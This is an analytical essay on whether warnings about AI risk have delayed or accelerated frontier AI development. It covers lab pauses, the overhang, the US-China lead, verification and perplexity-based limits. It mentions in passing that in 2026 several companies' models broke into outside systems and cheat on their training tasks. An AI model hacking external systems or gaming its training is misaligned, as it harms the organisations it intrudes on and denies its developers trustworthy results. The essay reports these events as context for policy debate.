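Some people who worry about AI refuse to work at AI companies, but others join because of that worry. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy since 2019, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He explained the decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). His job is closer to safety than to capabilities, though a model with a better character is also a better product. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, has recommended that engineers apply to Anthropic.

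*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that people who fear AI should join AI companies, including on capabilities teams. If they all stay away, the companies will still exist but employ a larger share of people who don't think about the danger. Those people would be less likely to hire safety researchers or use their findings. Governments would also find fewer respected AI researchers who supported a pause. The essay points to the 2023 extinction statement, whose organizers listed Yudkowsky after scientists who had advanced AI.

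The events of 2026 support part of this argument. The July statement on pacing drew attention because employees of frontier companies signed it, and Coxon was a credible witness because he had done the work that Soares asks people to refuse. The Anthropic leaders who decided to postpone pretraining also seem to have been afraid of AI. None of this could have happened if everyone with such fears had stayed out of these companies.

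But the essay also called it likely that people acting with "utmost caution" would build the first human-level AI. That looks much too hopeful after a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside systems. Worried employees did not prevent this, and by Coxon's account, those at Anthropic kept going because they expected a competitor to do worse. The reply to the essay pointed out that experts disagree about whether cautious builders would be enough to avoid disaster. It also noted the obvious benefit of refusal, that the companies would presumably make less progress.

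The replacement formula also applies to people who join, so an ordinary engineer speeds a company up by taking a job about as little as they would slow it down by refusing. Documented cases of worried people joining capabilities teams seem to outnumber those of worried people leaving, but this comparison favors the critics because it doesn't count people who never applied.

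## How long a delay lasts

When a company pauses, a rival can take its place at the frontier. If Anthropic stops for six weeks and OpenAI builds an equally capable model in the meantime, the pause sets Anthropic back six weeks but doesn't delay the frontier. A company can also make up lost time after it resumes, because it will have more chips and better ideas than when it stopped. How long a delay lasts therefore depends on how close the company's rivals are and how quickly it catches up.

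### When a rival gets there first

Suppose the leading company stops for a time d, while its closest rival, a time L behind, keeps working at its usual speed. The leader reaches its next milestone d late, and the rival gets there L after the leader would have. The frontier advances as soon as either of them arrives, so:

**delay to the frontier = the smaller of d and L**

| Lead over the closest rival | Delay from a six-week pause | Delay from a one-year pause |
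|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| One month | One month | One month |
| Six months | Six weeks | Six months |

When a leading company pauses, it delays the frontier only until a competitor catches up. After that, every further week of the pause hurts the company without delaying the frontier. A pause at a company that is already behind has no effect on the frontier.

Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart is the best available guide to L, though he is an interested party. It implies that a six-week pause by the leader could delay the frontier by between zero and six weeks. The effect of Anthropic's postponed pretraining run, for example, depends on whether Anthropic was about to lead and on what OpenAI and Google were about to finish.

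Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing, according to Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the employees who signed the July statement on pacing had a similar worry.

### Hidden models and rivals that slow down too

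The rule is hard to apply because outsiders cannot see L. They usually compare released models, so while Anthropic was holding back Mythos, they could have misjudged Anthropic's position by up to four months. Many of the leads in question are four months or less.

Rivals may also slow down, which makes a pause more effective. If the closest rival stops for a while before reaching the same milestone, its own pause adds to L. Suppose the leader has a one-month lead and stops for six weeks, and the rival then stops for two weeks after an accident. The rival reaches the milestone about six weeks after the leader would have without pausing, so nearly all of the six-week delay remains. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training in 2026, so together they may have delayed the frontier more than either would have alone. But the delay lasts only until another company reaches the milestone,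 and Google and xAI are not known to have stopped.

If the leading developer slows down, a rival that trains its models on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation, will slow down too, because it has less to copy. *America First*, an article in the newsletter mtslive, cites the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what contributed to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the estimate is about right, slowing American developers would probably also slow open models in other countries, though the article calls this speculation. It also suggests that American companies could keep their lead by slowing releases, because their internal work need not slow as much.

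### Catching up after a pause

While a company waits to train its next model, it keeps receiving chips and its researchers keep having ideas. When it resumes, it can train a larger model than it had planned. AI policy researchers call this accumulated potential an "overhang", and some consider it a reason not to pause.

Suppose the computing power available to a company doubles every nine months, which is roughly how fast sales of AI chips have been growing. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so by the end of the pause the company's computing power has grown by a factor of:

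**2^(1.4 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.11**

The postponed run can therefore be about 11% larger, the same size as a run started on that date would have been without a pause. If computing power were all that mattered, the company would be back on its old course as soon as it finished the postponed model.

Some of the delay would persist, because researchers learn from each new model and use it to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports simulations by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. In these simulations, a six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 6% of the pause. Lifland thinks the simulations slightly underestimate the delay. They also assume that the company's other research continues, as Anthropic's apparently has.

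The same group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build stronger ones. If the wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A two-week wait can have more effect than a six-week postponement because it recurs with every model and interrupts the process by which AI speeds up its own development. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures depend on many guesses about how AI research works, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

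The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much less impressed by the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that even if six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself rapidly, the waits would add up to at most 12 weeks. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

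A longer pause creates a larger overhang. At the same rate of growth, a company that paused for two years would end with more than six times the computing power it started with. Its next model might be much more capable than its last, and governments and the public would have had no intermediate models to learn from. Carlsmith, who supports being able to restrain AI development, lists this among the ways restraint could do harm.

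But people often take the overhang argument too far. An overhang can bring a company back to its old course after a pause, but it gives no reason to expect the company to get ahead of that course. The company cannot save up computing time, since a chip that sits idle for six weeks does not work twice as fast for the next six. It would also have received the same new chips without pausing.

A long pause might also reduce the number of chips. Companies pay for them with revenue and with money from investors who expect better models, so they might order fewer without new models to sell. If a two-year pause slowed the doubling of computing power to every 18 months, a company would end up with about two and a half times its initial computing power, instead of more than six times. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a loss of confidence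 could spread beyond AI companies and make money for data centers scarce.

This objection matters little for a six-week pause, because companies usually order chips many months ahead and Anthropic's investors welcomed its announcement. The objection is also weaker if companies restrict only research and keep selling their existing models, since that revenue would continue to pay for chips. A government worried about a sudden leap could raise a limit on research computing gradually instead of lifting it at once.

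A pause can even save time. Avi Parrack of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares developers to runners who finish sooner by not sprinting at the start. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that stops for two weeks to fix its security may avoid stopping for two months after an accident. If so, its voluntary pause did not delay the frontier, even if it made the company safer.

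### The American lead over China

If every American company slowed down together, their closest rivals would be Chinese. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can therefore slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This is the same rule applied to countries, with L as the American lead.

Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months, and Parrack puts it at a few months. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable as American ones and often cheaper. A six-week American pause would be shorter than most of these estimates.

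In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He thinks that has changed, and that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By his own estimate, that is longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need either a larger lead or China's cooperation. He wants to pursue both. He wants Washington to keep export controls on advanced chips and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad.

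Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is in computing power, where it leads China by about nine to one. If computing power doubles every nine months in both countries, China would need almost two and a half years to reach the current American level. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and attributes part of it to export controls.

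More computing power lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research roughly 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that speed, it could regain a lost six-week lead in about seven weeks. It could also match the Chinese company's pace with part of its chips and use the rest for safety.

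Parrack's figure is hard to reconcile with Axios' observation that Chinese open models have been closing the gap, because such a large advantage in speed should make the American lead grow. The figure is partly a forecast, since computing power becomes more useful for research as AI does more of the work. Copying is another likely explanation. Parrack warns that the lead means little if China can steal a model's weights or learn from its answers, and he argues that a slowdown would give American companies time to improve their security.

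Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, questions what Amodei means by a lead. One country might have the better model while the other has more robots, factories and electricity, and a few months' advantage on a test would not necessarily bring military domination. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous, because Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. If he is right, trying to lengthen the lead to gain time to slow down could cause the conflict the lead is supposed to prevent.

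### Beijing's answer

Two days after Amodei published his essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of sound global governance of AI. He called on all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development", according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

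The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complains that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiang has a point, since a government is unlikely to agree to slow down at the request of someone who also wants to cut off its supply of chips.

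Neither ministry offered to slow Chinese development, but their statements were mainly about American containment. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, expect that China's position could change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Chinese officials have also shown some concern about the danger. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

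The American government also refused. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Still, the White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay. A hotline would let the two governments warn each other about accidents like the Hugging Face breach, but it would not slow AI development.

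### Restraint as a signal

Some people who want a slowdown think that anyone following Amodei's rule would give up too early, because one country's restraint can change what the other does. Axios compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that a race to build superintelligence may not fit that model.

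He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a country believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. But if the competitor is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries could therefore settle into racing or into restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase a hare if they expect the others to leave.

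In a stag hunt, a country that assumes its competitor will race can cause a race, while visible restraint makes cooperation more likely. So Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far more than the American lead could provide.

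Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will race whatever the other does. So far there is little sign that restraint has persuaded anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed pauses by the end of August 2026, yet Beijing dismissed the call for pacing two weeks later. Those pauses were brief and voluntary, though, so they were a poor test of what China would do if the United States visibly stopped.

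### Checking that others have slowed down

A signal works only if the other side can see it. John Strand, who owns an American security firm, said in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) that slowing down works only for someone who believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". If each side can confirm that the other has stopped for six weeks, both can stop without changing who leads, and the pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks even if they were tied.

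The companies would first have to agree on what to check. Leicht and Singer mention limits on what models can do, on how companies divide their computing power, or on the resources they put into new models rather than existing ones. Computing power is probably the easiest to measure, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity. Carlsmith adds that the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage over anyone who wants to build such a model.

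An inspector who counts a company's chips still can't tell whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from ordinary use, because a model spends much of that stage generating answers. The inspector would need to learn what the chips were doing without learning the company's secrets. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology for this purpose, but Singer considers the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

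A simpler method is to rely on the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants every frontier company to admit. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects that bank supervisors have power because the government can punish the bank. He doubts that evaluators could restrain a company without such penalties. Evaluators could still tell rivals whether the company had kept its word, if the rivals trusted them and the company let them report their findings.

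No comparable evaluators are known to work in both American and Chinese companies. Carlsmith sees the international inspectors for nuclear material and chemical weapons as possible precedents. He also mentions a stranger idea, in which countries would make their data centers easy for others to attack if an agreement broke down.

A lead gives a country time to respond to cheating, so inspections would not have to be perfect. If the United States were six months ahead and inspectors could detect a secret Chinese training program within three months, American companies could resume development before losing their lead. With only a one-month lead, inspectors might not find the program until two months after China had caught up.

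## Adding up the delays and the speed-ups

If a company can pause for six weeks and delay later AI by only a few days, then founding a company a year early may not bring later AI forward by a year either. A fair comparison converts both into a change in the date when some later AI arrives:

**net shift in months = the total, over all effects, of size × attribution share × persistence**

Delays count as positive and speed-ups as negative, so a positive total means the warnings slowed AI down. Size is how many months late or early something happened. The attribution share is the part of that delay or speed-up that the warnings caused, and persistence is the part that remains when the later AI arrives.

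Delays and speed-ups can be added together only if they all refer to the arrival date of the same AI milestone, because an effect can be large for one milestone and small for a later one. OpenAI's founding, for example, might have brought the first popular chatbot forward by a year but fully automated AI research by only a month, if the supply of chips mostly determines when research is automated. Warnings about AI risk could even have sped up the chatbot and delayed automated research, in which case critics of risk advocacy would be right about the first and its defenders right about the second.

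### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people who fear AI start a leading laboratory a year before anyone else would have. Years later, their warnings contribute to four one-month pauses at the frontier and to a law that delays training by two months.

| Effect | Size in months | Attribution share | Persistence | Shift in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory founded early | −12 | 50% | 20% | −1.2 |
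| Four pauses | +4 | 50% | 25% | +0.5 |
| One law | +2 | 80% | 25% | +0.4 |
| Total | | | | −0.3 |

Here the warnings bring AI forward by 0.3 months, or about nine days. The next table shows the effect of changing one attribution share at a time.

| Attribution share changed | Total at 0% | Total at 50% | Total at 100% | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | +0.9 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 37.5% |
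| Pauses | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 80% |
| Law | −0.7 | −0.45 | −0.2 | Never |

The warnings slow AI overall if they account for less than 37.5% of the laboratory's early start, or for more than 80% of the pauses. The law cannot change the answer by itself, because it adds only half a month even if the warnings account for all of it.

Real disagreements over the inputs are wide enough to turn a net delay into a net speed-up. A critic could argue that the warnings deserve 80% of the blame for DeepMind's first big investment, since almost every other investor had refused. A defender could say 20%, because Peter Thiel had reasons to be interested in AGI unrelated to its dangers. With the other inputs unchanged, the critic would find a speed-up of about a month and the defender a delay of about two weeks.

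Small changes in the two persistence rates matter just as much, and nobody knows either rate to within five percentage points. If 15% of the laboratory's head start survives instead of 20%, the total is zero. If only 6% of the delay from the pauses persists, roughly the figure from the AI Futures Project's simulations of a six-week pretraining delay, the speed-up more than doubles, to about 0.7 months.

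### Why nobody can fill in the real numbers

Researchers can't estimate the effect of AI risk advocacy in the usual way, by comparing places that had a campaign with places that did not, because there is only one frontier of AI development. The few companies that advance it hire from one another, buy similar chips and have all heard the warnings, so none of them can show what an AI company would have done without the warnings.

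Anthropic's founders feared AI, built some of the most capable models in the world, and later held back or postponed several of them. Without warnings about AI risk, Anthropic would probably not exist and would have had no models to postpone. If it stopped for good, the frontier would be roughly where its rivals would have taken it had Anthropic never existed. Its pauses can therefore cancel some of what it added to the frontier, but they cause a net delay only if they also slow its rivals.

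One of the few numerical estimates of a speed-up also concerns Anthropic. In an online debate in 2023, a critic guessed that the company's existence would bring transformative AI forward by three to five months, mainly because competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. An opponent replied that releasing a product early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. Research would have continued even if ChatGPT had been released later, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much whenever it came out. The earlier release of ChatGPT also drew politicians' attention sooner, which counts against the speed-up for anyone who hopes that governments will slow AI down.

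The critic thought three to five months was too low if anything, since an early success attracts money and talent that lead to more early successes. But compounding alone does not lengthen a head start. If a technology doubles in ability every year, starting three months early brings every later level forward by exactly three months. The head start grows only if it raises the rate of growth, for instance by starting a race or speeding one up. ChatGPT may have done that, which is the best reason to think some early speed-ups have lasted.

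The sum also omits unrecorded refusals to work on AI, which makes the warnings seem to have sped up AI development more than they did.

Interested parties also control much of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, in which case publishing the best evidence about how fast AI is moving might make it move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers at least know how much is missing.

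### Reading the answer off trend lines

A chart of AI progress can't replace adding up the delays and speed-ups, because warnings that slowed AI should flatten the line, but new techniques can make it steeper. Epoch AI, an AI research group, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year.

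The years around the pause letter show how misleading it can be to judge advocacy's effect from the chart alone. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, the month of the letter, and fourteen months later the best model, GPT-4o, scored 129. Someone could credit the letter with one of the slowest years on record. The line became steeper in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, so the same person could blame the veto for the speed-up.

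AI risk advocacy had little to do with the faster AI progress that Epoch AI found. Epoch notes that the acceleration coincided with several technical changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. It also found that progress did not accelerate on one measure, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because companies have not recently focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like that.

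The overall line also hides differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their speed once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Whichever company was ahead at the time set the trend for the whole frontier.

METR explains Anthropic's acceleration differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI doing AI research. But nostalgebraist wonders whether Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The dispute matters a great deal for forecasts, but neither explanation involves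 warnings about AI.

The most dramatic trend is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among when predicting the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of an eight-sided die. Lower is better for both. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models on a sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

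The change of speed may be temporary, which would be less alarming. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that releases two years of improvements in a few months will look extremely fast for those months. METR's researchers have since offered a hypothesis for why loss broke from its earlier trend when broader capability indexes did not. They suggest that models differ in how well they use a longer written answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

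Even if AI has become seven times faster by every measure, the warnings could still have slowed it. A chart of how fast AI moved would look the same whether the warnings slowed it, sped it up or did nothing, because the chart doesn't show how fast AI would have moved without them. The index actually rose by 14 points a year. If it would have risen by 15 without the warnings, they slowed AI down. If it would have risen by 14, they had no effect, and if it would have risen by 13, they sped AI up.

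The delays at issue are also too small to see. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. Epoch AI's 90% range for a single model, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159 to 166, a span equal to more than five months of progress. A trend through many models is more precise, but a delay of a few weeks would still be hard to find in it, let alone the few days that may remain after a company catches up.

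### The argument over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures because he wants companies to use perplexity to control how fast they develop AI. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that other techniques mainly put it to use. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He acknowledges that the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thinks shared safety measures are more urgent.

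Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

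Pretraining loss doesn't capture all capability gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's table has a smaller gap, from 129 to 147. Even an 18-point gain is about 15 months of progress at the recent rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

The omission is even larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4, released in the month of the pause letter, and GPT-5.2, released at the end of 2025. Yet OpenAI's models gained 27 points on Epoch AI's index over the same period.

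Perplexity is an incomplete measure of the effect of warnings. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining should show up in its loss curve because its next model will arrive later, but OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning will not. A tally based on loss would therefore leave out most of the training pauses of 2026.

Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into pieces in different ways, which changes their scores. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between its own models. OpenAI also concedes that its sample of unseen text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

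Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a simple example of how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen et al. also think that reinforcement learning might be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, whatever the limit on perplexity. They would still welcome the limit, because any real standard would be an advance and companies could amend a flawed one later.

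Kaplan is right that perplexity cannot fully measure speed, but Pachocki did not say it could. His proposal includes other measurements, and he lists progress outside pretraining as one of its difficulties. Those other measurements have problems too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

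### Early and late months

A month of delay is worth more at some times than at others, so even a correct total would not show whether the warnings did any good. In 2011 there was no chatbot to study and hardly anyone worked on safety. A month of delay in 2026 gives thousands of people more time to study models that can already hack into companies and cheat on their training tasks. This is part of why Amodei, who thought the 2023 pause proposal made little sense, now wants more time.

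The worked example shows how much timing can matter. The laboratory brings AI forward by 1.2 months, while the pauses and the law delay it by 0.9. Suppose the speed-up removed time early on, when researchers could do little with it, and the delays added time just before AI became dangerous. If a late month is worth over a third more than an early one, the delays do more good than the speed-up does harm, even though AI still arrives nine days sooner.

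The faster progress is, the more improvement a delay postpones. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2022 to 2025, a six-week delay would postpone a fall in loss of about 0.0025. If the rate since February 2026 continues, the same delay would postpone a fall of about 0.018, roughly seven times as much.

If safety research is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, developers might do best to get as close as they can and then stop. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, lists this among the reasons people give for not slowing AI down early in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). This plan requires someone to know where the danger begins and to be able to stop everyone there. Nobody can do either at present, so a month of delay taken a little too early is much safer than one planned for the last moment.

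Early months also have uses that late ones cannot replace, because training researchers, passing laws and building trust between governments takes years and cannot all be done in a six-week pause. If DeepMind and OpenAI brought AI forward by a year, they may have left a year less for this work.

A month of delay late in AI development is also worth less if companies use it to prepare for faster progress afterward. Under a limit on perplexity alone, they could keep discovering better training methods and save them until the limit rose. Competitors could steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues argue that saving up methods makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained. They would prefer to limit research on better pretraining methods as well as the training itself.

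### What a delay costs

Some people see the early laboratory as a benefit and the pauses as a harm. The best-known version of this view is Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths. Grace mentions a more personal version, in which a delay hardly matters to future generations, but people alive today could die just before AI could have saved them.

One of Grace's own examples of restraint shows how much harm it can do. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Nobody can know whether an earlier vaccine would have worked, but if it had, it would have saved a great many lives.

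A rough calculation can compare this loss with the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths (again an invented figure), each month of delay would result in about 500,000 more deaths. There are a little over eight billion people, so a month's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 16,000. People who put that chance at 10% or more should find this a small reduction to require.

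But delay doesn't automatically reduce the risk. If companies used the month only to collect more chips, or if a careless rival took the lead, people would lose the cures and get nothing in return. The objection is therefore strongest against delays that nobody uses to make AI safer. It is weak against most of the delays so far, because companies soon made up the lost time and neither the cures nor the dangers were postponed much.

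### Where people come down

Émile Torres and other critics think that risk advocacy has sped AI up. Their case relies mostly on what happened before 2023, and Grace inadvertently supports it. She wrote in December 2022 that people worried about extinction had long dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI down, although they often tried not to speed it up. For about two decades, the warnings helped start AI companies but produced almost no organized attempts at delay. Over that period, advocacy very probably sped AI up more than it slowed it down.

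Whether the net effect is still negative depends mainly on how much of that early lead has lasted. Critics who think OpenAI set off a race that would not otherwise have begun for years can count every delay since 2023 and still find a large net speed-up. But nobody has established when someone else would have released a successful chatbot.

Others think the warnings made almost no difference in either direction. Cheaper chips and the transformer would have led to powerful AI anyway, companies replace most of the people who refuse to work for them, and customers want reliable products whether or not anyone warns of extinction. Popular culture had also spread the idea of dangerous machines long before most AI researchers discussed it, through films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984).

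This view is plausible for most individual effects, since so many of them shrink to days. But a total near zero can also come from a large speed-up and a large delay that cancel out, as they nearly do in the worked example. In that case, advocates could change the result by repeating what slowed AI and avoiding what sped it up, whereas if every effect is tiny, it hardly matters what they do next.

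The history of other technologies gives some support to the view that warnings have slowed AI overall. Grace argues that people often slow down or abandon valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, citing nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. Economic pressure is also weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

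Grace thinks people who despair of slowing AI mistakenly treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless. Her first guess was that trying to slow at least some AI research was probably right, and she complained that others demanded far more certainty about this plan than about their own plans to make superintelligence safe.

Her examples show that people can slow a technology, not that they have slowed AI. Skeptics answer that AI is harder to slow because its economic benefits are larger, its worst dangers are less visible than a reactor meltdown, and many countries would have to act together quickly. The hacking incidents of 2026 made the dangers more visible, and pauses followed. Still, the record so far supports a net delay only if we assume that most of the early speed-up has already faded, or that other companies would have filled the gap quickly.

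Grace also relays the blogger Scott Alexander's warning that criticism may discourage the most careful developers while reckless ones carry on. Adding up the delays and speed-ups would miss this effect, because the total measures only when AI arrives, not who builds it. The two companies that disclosed training pauses in 2026 were among those whose leaders had taken warnings about AI risk most seriously.

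Nobody can know the exact total, or perhaps even whether it is a net delay or a net speed-up, but people sometimes use this uncertainty to avoid questions that have answers. For example, internal company schedules would show when OpenAI meant to start its largest reinforcement learning run and whether Anthropic had really planned to begin pretraining in November. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made public emails about why OpenAI was founded, and another lawsuit could make public similar records about the pauses.
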